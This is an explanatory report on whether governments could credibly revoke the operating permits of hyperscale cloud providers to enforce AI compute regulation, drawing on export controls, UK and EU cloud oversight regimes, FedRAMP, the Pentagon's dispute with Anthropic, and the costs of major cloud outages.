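# Revoking the operating permits of hyperscale cloud providers: is the threat credible?

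## Cloud providers and the permit they could lose

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet, and hyperscalers are the companies that do this at the largest scale. The best known are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. In recent years researchers and lawmakers have proposed that governments license the most powerful AI systems, and some of their proposals would have the companies that own the data centres help enforce the rules. Under the strongest version, such a company would need an operating permit to offer the services the scheme covers, and a regulator could revoke the permit if the company let unlawful AI training go on in its data centres. Banks, hospitals and governments also run their systems on these companies' machines, so it is uncertain whether any regulator would revoke one.

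### What a hyperscaler sells

A hyperscaler's customers rent processors, storage and network connections instead of buying machines. The industry calls this basic product Infrastructure as a Service. The hyperscaler owns and maintains the building and hardware, and the customer decides what to run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes customers ranging from individuals and small firms to large corporations and government agencies. Most of these customers' work is unrelated to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

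Training a frontier model is an unusual job even for a hyperscaler. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, using an enormous amount of data. Engineers measure the work in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A US bill discussed below sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that lower rate, one H100 would need roughly 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand would need about a month if they worked as one machine.

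The chips used to train a large AI system divide the work and have to exchange results after every step, so slow connections leave them idle. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips in the same place. The largest clusters are now well beyond that size, and operators can join separate sites with fast links. Building at this scale takes land, electricity, cooling and a very large sum of money before the first customer arrives, and the cost per chip falls as the site grows. Few companies can do this, so most AI developers rent computing capacity.

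Any firm that runs AI chips, for itself or for customers, is a compute operator. Hyperscalers are the largest, and several also develop AI. Google trains its models in its own data centres. OpenAI built its early frontier models on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic has partnerships with Amazon and Google.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Governments often regulate one group through another. Airlines in the United States must keep security plans and passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks have similar duties to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues argue that compute operators could play a similar part in regulating AI, in four roles. They argue that this would be easier to organise than in banking, because far fewer companies can host frontier training than can hold deposits.

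As a securer, the operator protects a developer's model weights and trade secrets from theft. It already provides locks, guards and firewalls, and keeps each customer's work separate. Heim and colleagues judged these measures adequate against opportunistic thieves if the customer also invests in security, but inadequate against a patient, well-funded attacker.

Acting as a record keeper requires little new work from a cloud provider, which already has to know how many chips a customer used, and for how long, to send a bill. If the provider keeps those records and ties them to a real legal person, investigators can later trace a dangerous model back to whoever trained it.

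A verifier also checks whether the customer is telling the truth. An operator can probably use data it already holds to tell a large training run from other work and estimate how many operations the run consumed. It cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. A developer could also split a run among several operators so that none saw all of it, which is why Heim and colleagues want all operators to report in the same format.

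The cloud provider acts as enforcer by withholding computing power. It might refuse to start a run above a set size until the developer shows an AI licence, which permits the developer to train or run such a model. It might also slow a suspicious job while someone investigates, or close the account. Cloud companies routinely close accounts, but in 2024 they could not block a particular model everywhere it ran in the cloud without inspecting the customer's work.

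### Cutting off a customer and closing an operator

A cloud operator can cut off a developer that has broken the rules, perhaps on a regulator's order. Only that developer loses access to its chips, and the operator can restore the service the next day. If the state withdraws the operator's own permit, however, the operator loses the right to supply the service at all, so every customer of that service loses its supplier, including those who have never trained a model.

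A scheme that relies on operators needs a penalty such as revoking their permits, or at least a serious fine, because an operator has reasons to ignore violations by a frontier developer, which is a very large customer. Where the operator and the developer are the same company, cutting off the developer hardly works as a penalty, since the company would have to cut itself off. Heim and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty and insist that a technology company should not escape the rules by labelling its training runs as internal use. That establishes who has the duties, but not what happens to a company that ignores them.

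### Who would license compute operators

Most of the published proposals give operators duties without requiring them to hold a permit. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) takes its main idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who is opening an account. The US government would set a threshold in total operations. Operators supplying more than that amount would have to identify the customer, watch for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile, and the government could require them to refuse service to particular entities. The plan also includes an office in the Department of Commerce to run the scheme and diplomacy to spread it, but no operating permit. The case for acting through the cloud is largely that an operator can shut off remote access at any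 moment, whereas a government cannot call back a chip after export.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 sought to make US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's SB 1047, from the 2023–2024 legislative session, would have required anyone operating a computing cluster to adopt written procedures for customers who rented enough capacity to train a model the bill covered, but the governor vetoed it. Proposals for approval regulation, modelled on drug licensing, mostly concern developers, who would need a regulator's consent before training or releasing a large model. Under such AI licences, a cloud provider could lose its customers' business without holding a permit itself.

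Heim and colleagues come closer to describing an operating permit, though only in a footnote about security standards. They suggest that a government could enforce such standards by chartering operators or by attaching the standards to a licence to acquire AI chips. Chartering would resemble US banking law, which forbids a firm to take federally insured deposits unless it has a charter as a bank, credit union or thrift. The United States has since done something similar to the licensing option for chip exports to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient, as a condition of the export licence, to screen its users and keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely.

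The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains the most drastic penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw AI systems that surpass human abilities across most domains. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After the pause, a firm would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

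A company that only rents out chips does not obviously build or sell AI systems. Google, which also builds models, would need a charter as a developer. The penalties reach more widely, and in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill, they cover any person or entity that tries to violate or circumvent the pause or the ban. People would face up to 20 years in prison, and entities would face "the corporate death penalty". The summary does not define that phrase, which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. A hyperscaler that knowingly hosted a forbidden training run might well count as circumventing the pause. The summary does not address what would then happen to its other customers.

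No international AI permit exists, and no international body can grant or withdraw one. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence. Heim and colleagues think oversight through cloud operators depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move their work somewhere with laxer rules. For now, an operating permit would have to be national. Britain and the European Union already hold some powers over cloud providers, but they created them to protect banks and essential services rather than to license AI.

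### The US remote-access rule

The closest thing in force to a permit for supplying AI computing power comes from US export controls. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that a Chinese company barred from buying advanced US chips could still rent them in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, tried to close that gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

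Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau decides each application on its merits and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

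The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites.

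The duty applies to operators as well as exporters. If a data centre bought its chips for another purpose and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster regards some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements as contestable. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January.

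A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports, so the American hyperscalers keep their access to chips in those countries.

Unlike an operating permit, the licence covers only particular chips and a particular use of them. A hyperscaler does not need one to host a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and if the bureau refuses one, the hyperscaler loses only some Chinese business.

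The general penalties of export law apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page gives the criminal maximum as 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The administrative fine can reach $374,474 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlawful shipment of $1 billion worth of chips could in principle bring a $2 billion fine. The U.S. Code also lets the government revoke a licence and bar the offender from exporting controlled items. Losing export privileges is the closest of these penalties to losing an operating permit, because a global cloud company that could no longer ship US chips to its foreign sites would find it very hard to expand them.

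In practice, large companies have paid financial penalties. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports a $252 million settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and a $95 million penalty against the chip-design software maker Cadence. The US official who announced the Applied Materials settlement called it the statutory maximum and argued that the maximum was too low. Legislation pending in Congress could increase the fines, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

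The bureau has been more careful with machines that are already running. Its guidance of May 2026 does not, until further notice, require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using chips they have already installed (analysed by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). The November rule's warning to existing data centres also concerns future exports. In both cases the bureau put pressure on operators through future chip deliveries without interrupting their current service, even though the US government wanted to keep the customers at issue away from the chips.

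Fully revoking a hyperscaler's operating permit would shut down its service, harming millions of customers who had done nothing wrong. The hyperscaler and the regulator both know this, so the hyperscaler may not expect the regulator ever to do it.

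## Powers regulators already hold over cloud providers

No government yet issues a permit specifically for supplying AI computing power, so nobody has revoked one. But financial regulators in Britain and the European Union can stop banks from using a hyperscaler, and the United States has general rules on how an agency may withdraw a licence. The British and European powers have limits that protect customers and also the provider.

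### The UK's critical third parties

More than 65% of UK financial firms used the same four cloud providers in 2020, according to PwC Legal's *From outsourcing to infrastructure* (2026). Regulators could question a bank about its supplier but had little authority over the supplier. Parliament changed this in 2023 by adding a chapter on critical third parties to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The Treasury designates these companies, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly.

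The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA lists four companies: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The regulators' rules bind only these legal entities and not the much larger groups they belong to, although the regulators can demand information from the rest of each group. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes a Treasury letter to Parliament promising to designate "only a small number" of providers. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, has suggested that the government may one day need to consider designating specific AI firms too.

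Oversight covers only the provider's systemic services to finance, as the Treasury said when it announced the designations in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The scheme does not cover a hospital that rents servers from Amazon or an AI developer that rents chips. The regulators may make rules only about services to financial firms, so a provider would not break them merely by hosting an unlawful training run. The scheme is therefore no substitute for an AI operating permit, but it is the clearest existing case of a legislature defining a regulator's powers over a hyperscaler.

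### When a UK prohibition would be lawful

If a regulator considers that a critical third party has broken a requirement of the scheme, it may publish a notice against that provider under section 312R of the Act. The notice can forbid the provider from serving financial firms, or forbid the firms from continuing to use it. It can also block new contracts while leaving existing ones in place, or attach conditions to the service.

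Two other provisions together make a sudden, complete prohibition hard to justify. Section 312L(2) lets the Treasury designate a company only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. Section 312R(4)(b) lets a regulator impose a prohibition only if it is satisfied that this will not threaten the same stability or confidence. The penalty therefore applies only to companies whose sudden absence the Treasury considers dangerous. If a regulator ordered Microsoft's designated entity to stop serving all UK financial firms immediately, it would cause the disruption that justified the designation, and it could hardly be satisfied that this posed no threat.

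The provisions do not quite contradict each other, because a regulator can announce a prohibition in advance and give banks time to move, whereas a failure comes without warning. The Treasury may also judge a company's services together, so a provider can be critical even if the financial system could easily do without one of its products.

Section 312R(3) allows a notice to treat different services and different customers differently. A regulator might bar a provider from selling one badly secured database product to banks while letting its storage and processing services continue. It might forbid the provider to sign new financial customers, or exempt firms that have no alternative provider. For AI permits, this is called partial revocation, and the Act makes it the realistic form of the penalty.

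The more the financial system depends on a service, the harder it is for a regulator to prohibit it lawfully. A regulator could stop a provider from selling banks an obscure product it has neglected, but the provider would have a strong legal argument against a ban on its most heavily used product, even if it had neglected that too. A long transition would weaken that argument, and with enough time even a complete ban might be lawful. Banks would then have to move to the few other providers of similar size, leaving the financial system dependent on fewer suppliers than before.

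The stability test also covers only harm to the financial system as a whole, so the Act does not expressly forbid a prohibition that would badly hurt one small bank. The regulators' own policy goes further. In its statement on enforcement, the Bank of England (2024) undertakes to consider the need for penalties that are unlikely to harm the resilience of "any regulated firm" using the provider. This does not rule out a harmful penalty, but it gives some weight to each customer's dependence on the provider.

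The same policy requires the regulator to consider whether other suppliers are available and whether firms need a transitional period. A footnote gives an example of a suitable penalty, in which the regulator stops a provider from offering one service until it has fixed certain problems. The policy gives no example of a regulator removing a provider from the financial sector altogether.

### Procedure, appeals and the missing fine

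A regulator that suspects a breach would normally appoint investigators, who can demand documents and compel people to answer questions. The regulator must consult the other two authorities before using its powers. If it wants to impose a prohibition, it sends a warning notice with the proposed terms and its reasons, hears the response, and then issues a decision notice. At the Bank of England, a committee separate from the investigators decides contested cases. The parties can also settle, and the Bank considers 28 days reasonable for settlement talks, or longer in complex cases.

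The warning goes to the provider and to any financial firms the notice would affect. Those firms can also challenge a prohibition in the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, even if the provider does not. A hyperscaler could therefore have support in the litigation from its customers, such as a bank facing an expensive move to another provider.

Regulators can act more quickly under section 312N, which lets a regulator direct a critical third party to do something, or to refrain from it, whenever this appears necessary or expedient for one of the regulator's objectives. The provider need not have broken any rule, and the direction can take effect at once if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary. The provider can still make representations and go to the Tribunal. If the direction is meant to reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the financial system, the provider and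 its staff are immune from claims for damages over what they do to comply, unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights law. The power suits an order to repair a weakness better than an order to shut down, although the Act's wording is broad enough to cover an order to stop a particular activity.

The regulators say they may use formal oversight powers early. In their joint account of how they will oversee these companies (Bank of England, 2024), they write that such powers are "not merely" a last resort and that providers should not treat their dealings with regulators as a negotiation. The powers in question are information demands, expert reviews and directions. The document deals with penalties for breaches separately, so it is not evidence that the regulators would be as quick to prohibit a service.

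Regulators cannot fine the provider. The Act's chapter on critical third parties lets them censure it and restrict its services, but PwC Legal confirms that the chapter includes no financial penalty. The Act does allow regulators to fine authorised firms such as banks, and anyone who disobeys a prohibition counts as having broken a requirement of the Act. Regulators could therefore fine a bank that kept using a prohibited cloud service.

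Regulators usually impose fines when criticism is too weak and a ban too disruptive. They cannot fine critical third parties, so they would have to rely on directions or on conditions attached to the service. *DEPP 6A.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of the FCA's enforcement handbook, includes general guidance that favours a suspension or restriction where this would deter more effectively than a fine alone. That comparison makes little sense for a company the FCA cannot fine. For critical third parties, the handbook adds that the FCA may act when a provider has ignored a direction, contravened a requirement or broken the rules, if action is "appropriate and proportionate".

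There is almost no record of how regulators use these powers. The four companies had until mid-October 2026 to submit their first self-assessments, and they have a year from designation to produce a plan for handling incidents. Regulators have issued no prohibition so far. In *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, the law firm Morrison Foerster regards the meaning of "proportionate" as unclear until regulators start to act. Given the two stability provisions and the Bank's policy, an early prohibition would most likely be narrow and slow to take effect, if regulators issued one at all.

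### DORA puts the order on the bank

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), lets EU authorities make a bank stop using a cloud provider. They address the order to the bank rather than the provider.

The three EU supervisory bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets choose the providers that DORA treats as critical. They announced the first list on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three bodies collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, assessed how important and how replaceable each supplier was, and gave the suppliers a chance to object. The list has 19 companies, including Oracle's Dutch company and the same Amazon, Google and Microsoft entities that Britain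 later designated. The European Banking Authority leads the oversight of all 19, according to PwC Legal (2026).

The lead overseer can investigate a provider and recommend changes, for example to its encryption, contract terms or use of subcontractors. The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) requires the overseer to give the provider 30 days, before making a recommendation, to show how it would affect customers outside finance. The overseer must also try to minimise disruption to those customers. A hospital that shares a provider with a bank therefore has some protection under DORA, whereas the British stability test covers the hospital's troubles only if they spread to the financial system.

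If the provider resists, the European Union's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022) sets out a long route to suspension:

1. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendations or give reasons for refusing. If it does not answer, or answers inadequately, the lead overseer names it publicly.
2. National regulators tell the banks and other financial firms they supervise about the risks, and the firms have to take those risks into account.
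3. If a regulator thinks a firm has done too little, it warns the firm that it may order a suspension within 60 days unless the firm makes suitable contractual arrangements.
4. As a last resort, the regulator can order the firm to suspend all or part of its use of the service until the provider has dealt with the risks. Where necessary, it can require the firm to end the contract, again in whole or in part.

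If every party used all the time allowed, about 150 days would pass between the overseer's first approach about a recommendation and the suspension order. The regulator must then give the firm the further time it needs to change its contracts and carry out its exit plan. The provider can also agree to comply at any stage, so a suspension would normally affect only a provider that had refused for many months to fix a known problem.

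DORA has no equivalent of section 312R(4)(b), under which a British regulator would have to stop if financial stability were in doubt. An EU regulator must consider whether a suspension would endanger the continuity of the financial firm's business, but this risk does not give the provider an absolute defence. The regulator weighs it alongside the gravity and duration of the provider's failings, whether they were deliberate, and whether they facilitated financial crime. In law, at least, an EU regulator could therefore accept some disruption to get banks away from a dangerous supplier.

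The European power may be harder to use in full. The lead overseer makes recommendations, but the authorities that supervise each financial firm decide whether it must suspend its use of the provider. French and German regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same provider. The lead overseer can issue non-binding, non-public opinions to encourage consistency. Ending a hyperscaler's whole European financial business would take many separate decisions, each addressed to firms that had failed to manage the risk, so a bank that had prepared well might be able to keep the provider.

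Section 312R(2)(b) allows a UK regulator to forbid firms to continue receiving a service. PwC Legal's comparison of the UK system with DORA lists no British trigger that compels firms to terminate contracts, which is true only of automatic triggers. In practice, a UK regulator can punish the provider for a breach, while under DORA the question is whether each bank can safely stay with a provider that has ignored advice.

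Under DORA, the lead overseer must impose a daily penalty on a provider that fails to supply information, submit to an inspection or report on its remedies, after at least 30 days' notice. The maximum is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day and roughly $500 million in total, or half a percent of annual turnover. This makes it cheaper to cooperate than to refuse, but a provider that meets these obligations can still reject a recommendation to change its service without incurring the penalty.

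A provider from outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation to keep serving EU financial firms. This requirement is meant to give the authorities a company within reach of their courts. It resembles a condition of market entry, but no agency issues a permit when the provider complies.

Oversight of the 19 providers has only just begun, with the first plans covering 2026, and no authority is known to have used Article 42 to order a suspension or end to the use of a hyperscaler. British and EU supervisors agreed in January 2026 to coordinate and share information. All four corporate groups that Britain oversees also have a company on the EU list, so a weakness that one side finds in any of them may now cause that group problems with both.

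### NIS2 and the authorisation that may not exist

The NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022) is broader than DORA and covers cloud providers whoever their customers are. It sets cybersecurity duties for essential services, including large cloud companies, power grids, hospitals and banks. Because it is a directive, each member state must write the regulators' powers into national law.

Article 32(5) applies when milder measures, such as warnings and binding instructions, have failed. The national authority gives the company a deadline to comply. If the company misses it, the authority can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation for some or all of the company's services, or ask the relevant body or court to do so. The suspension lasts only until the company complies, and the company is entitled to a fair hearing and an effective legal remedy.

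On paper, Article 32(5) of NIS2 is closer to revoking an operating permit than anything in DORA, because it acts on the provider's own permission and can affect its whole service. But cloud companies generally do not need an authorisation to operate in the EU. NIS2 makes them register, mainly so that authorities know who they are. A regulator could suspend a company's security certificate, and the company might lose government contracts as a result, but there is no underlying permit whose suspension would shut down the service. If the EU later required permits for large AI data centres, Article 32(5) could become a much stronger power without any change to its wording.

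The article also lets the authority ask for a temporary ban on the chief executive or legal representative exercising managerial functions at the company. This sanction does not depend on a permit, and customers would keep their service. NIS2 also provides for fines on essential companies, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How a US agency withdraws a licence

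The United States has no general permit for cloud services, but the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets a default procedure for withdrawing federal licences (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)). The Act defines a licence to include permits, certificates, approvals and charters, so an AI operating permit would almost certainly qualify unless Congress made an exception.

Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the conduct at issue and a chance to show that it complies or to come into compliance. A hyperscaler that had kept poor records of its customers could therefore fix its systems and keep its permit, however serious the gaps had been. Lawyers sometimes call this a second chance. It makes sense when the aim is to get a faulty system repaired, but it suits AI training less well, because a developer may have already finished the forbidden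 model and copied its weights elsewhere by the time of the notice.

The agency can revoke a permit without offering a second chance if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A cloud company that knowingly hosted an unlawful training run would therefore have little claim to a warning. The public-interest exception is of limited help. An agency could invoke it to act quickly against a dangerous training run, but the provider would reply that the public has an equally urgent interest in keeping hospitals and payment systems online.

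Section 558(c) also keeps a licence for a continuing activity valid past its expiry date until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied on time. A regulator that delayed its decision to avoid an open confrontation would therefore leave the hyperscaler in business.

Congress can write different rules for a particular licence. The 2018 export control statute, for example, exempts the functions it covers from section 558 and much of the rest of the Administrative Procedure Act. The government therefore has more freedom to revoke a licence under the November 2026 remote-access rule than an ordinary regulator has to revoke an operating permit. Anyone drafting a compute licensing law would have to decide whether to include a similar exemption, and that decision would matter as much as the size of the penalties.

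### FedRAMP and Microsoft's GCC High

One federal scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), does approve cloud services individually. It checks the security of commercial cloud products for government use. An approved provider can sell the product to many agencies without repeating the whole review for each, although each agency still gives its own authorisation before putting data on the system.

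Approval comes with continuous monitoring. When a provider falls short, FedRAMP can review the failing in detail, demand a corrective action plan, suspend the approval and finally revoke it. Agencies that already use the product must then decide whether to keep their own authorisations. Revocation shuts the product out of a government market and damages the provider's reputation, but private customers can continue as before. Like the British prohibition, it is partial, applying to one product and one class of customer.

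Microsoft's GCC High, a version of its cloud for sensitive government work that defence contractors use heavily, suggests how dependence can weaken such a scheme before revocation comes up. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP had approved GCC High although reviewers doubted that Microsoft had documented its security well enough for them to judge it. According to ProPublica, one reason for the approval was that agencies were already using the product.

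When a reviewer rejects a new service, the government loses an opportunity to use it. But agencies and contractors were already using GCC High by the time FedRAMP made its decision, so a rejection would have forced them either to move their work or to carry on with a product that had publicly failed its review. The reviewers were in much the same position as a regulator considering whether to revoke a permit. The case is direct evidence that a provider can gain protection from a security regulator by becoming widely used first, although officials had other considerations besides existing users, and the case does not prove that GCC High was unsafe. If a compute licensing scheme arrived after the largest data centres were full of customers, regulators would face the same problem as soon as they had to decide which existing operators deserved a permit.

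### Countries that license cloud operators

China comes closest to requiring a general operating permit. A company offering cloud services to the public there needs a telecommunications licence, which the authorities can withdraw. Foreign hyperscalers have mostly worked through Chinese licence holders. Sinnet operates Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, NWCD operates the one in Ningxia, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure. The local operator therefore holds the licence, while much of the technology belongs to the foreign company. In principle, Chinese regulators could take the business away from a local operator and let another run the same platform. Regulators do not have this option where a hyperscaler holds its own permit and runs everything itself.

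Malaysia has required cloud providers to hold a licence under its Communications and Multimedia Act since January 2022. It is a class licence, which works much like an annual registration. A company that meets the standard conditions can register without the regulator examining it in depth. The state gets a list of operators and can cancel their licences.

Singapore's 2024 amendments to its Cybersecurity Act provide for the government to designate major cloud and data-centre services and impose security and reporting duties on them. This approach is closer to Britain's regime for critical third parties than to China's licensing system.

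None of these countries is known to have revoked a hyperscaler's permission to operate. This is weak evidence about whether the threat is credible, because regulators may be afraid to revoke, or companies may obey because they believe regulators would. The second explanation is at least plausible in China, where the state has shown in other industries that it will impose heavy losses on large technology companies.

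### The Pentagon cuts off Anthropic

The US government has shown that it will sometimes cut off a technology supplier it relies on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously associated mainly with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries.

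President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon, which was already using Claude, and agencies in a similar position up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That would have threatened Anthropic's access to Amazon's and Google's clouds, because both companies also supply the military. The formal designation was narrower. By Anthropic's account, it covered the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts, not contractors' other business with the company.

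Anthropic challenged two government designations under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

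The Pentagon's decision shows that a government can give up a supplier it has come to depend on, but it is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a hyperscaler. The Pentagon was a customer as well as an authority, so much of the burden of switching fell on the government itself. The government could turn to other AI developers, and Anthropic remained free to sell to the rest of the economy. A bank or hospital with no military work lost nothing, but if a regulator fully revoked a hyperscaler's permit, customers like these would lose their supplier.

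## What customers would lose if a hyperscale cloud had to stop

A full revocation would harm customers and others who did nothing wrong. The size of their losses would depend mainly on how many customers use the provider and how long they have to leave.

### How many customers share a few providers

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures that Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Oracle and Alibaba came next with 4% each.

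Customers in a particular region may have less choice than the world figures suggest. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that Microsoft and Amazon each supplied 30–40% of Infrastructure as a Service in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google supplied 5–10%. The market for platform services, the ready-made databases and tools on which customers build their own software, is less concentrated. But the smaller companies in that market run their products on rented infrastructure, so a business with no Amazon contract may still depend on Amazon.

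In 2020, most UK financial firms were already using the same four cloud providers. The CMA concludes that Microsoft and Amazon appear to be the largest suppliers to the public sector, but it gives no percentages. Dependence in health care is harder to measure, because a hospital often buys its records system from a specialist firm that rents servers from a hyperscaler.

An AI licensing scheme is concerned with a provider's AI chips, which serve far fewer customers than the rest of its cloud. The CMA found that few customers rented AI chips as infrastructure, and that they were mainly AI developers. Nearly all the harm to banks and hospitals would therefore come from stopping the provider's other services.

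### The Amazon failure of October 2025

Amazon's Northern Virginia region, a large group of data centres, failed late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and took about 14 and a half hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, one of Amazon's database services. Two copies of a program were updating the same addresses. One had fallen far behind and replaced the current list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address in that region. Engineers had to repair the fault by hand.

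Amazon restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the system that manages its rented servers depended on DynamoDB. When the database came back, this system had to reconnect to so many machines that it stopped making progress, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering it. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not reliably start new ones until early afternoon. For nearly three hours customers could not open support cases, and some could not sign in to Amazon's control panel even for other regions.

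Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that the AWS outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025). According to the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, the outage probably affected more than 2,000 large organisations and perhaps 70,000 in all, including Snapchat, Coinbase and Venmo (CIR Magazine, *AWS outage*). CyberCube expected insurers to pay between $38 million and $581 million, probably towards the low end. Policies typically have a waiting period before they cover a supplier's failure (Bloomberg, *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*), so a company may get nothing for an outage of a few hours.

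### CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was much more expensive, although it was not a cloud outage. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and many other organisations. The company withdrew the update in about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

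Parametrix (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Health care lost $1.9 billion and banking $1.1 billion, and Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the total. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that the outage affected every airline in the Fortune 500 and about three quarters of the top health-care organisations and banks. Yet CrowdStrike had only about 15% of its market in 2023. Stopping a hyperscaler with a quarter of the cloud market could also affect far more than a quarter of large organisations, because many use several clouds for different jobs.

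A longer failure, at Change Healthcare in 2024, did more harm to patients. The company passes claims and payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It disconnected its systems in February after a ransomware attack, and some of its main services stayed down for weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care and 94% a financial effect. Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, advanced billions of dollars to clinics and hospitals that could not collect their usual payments. Change was a specialist supplier rather than a general cloud, but its failure gives some idea of what happens when hospitals lose a shared system for longer than they can manage without it.

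### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) describes structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Several large UAE banks had trouble with their apps and phone lines, although The National could not confirm that the damage was the cause. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay also reported outages, and the ride-hailing app Careem went down for a time, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*.

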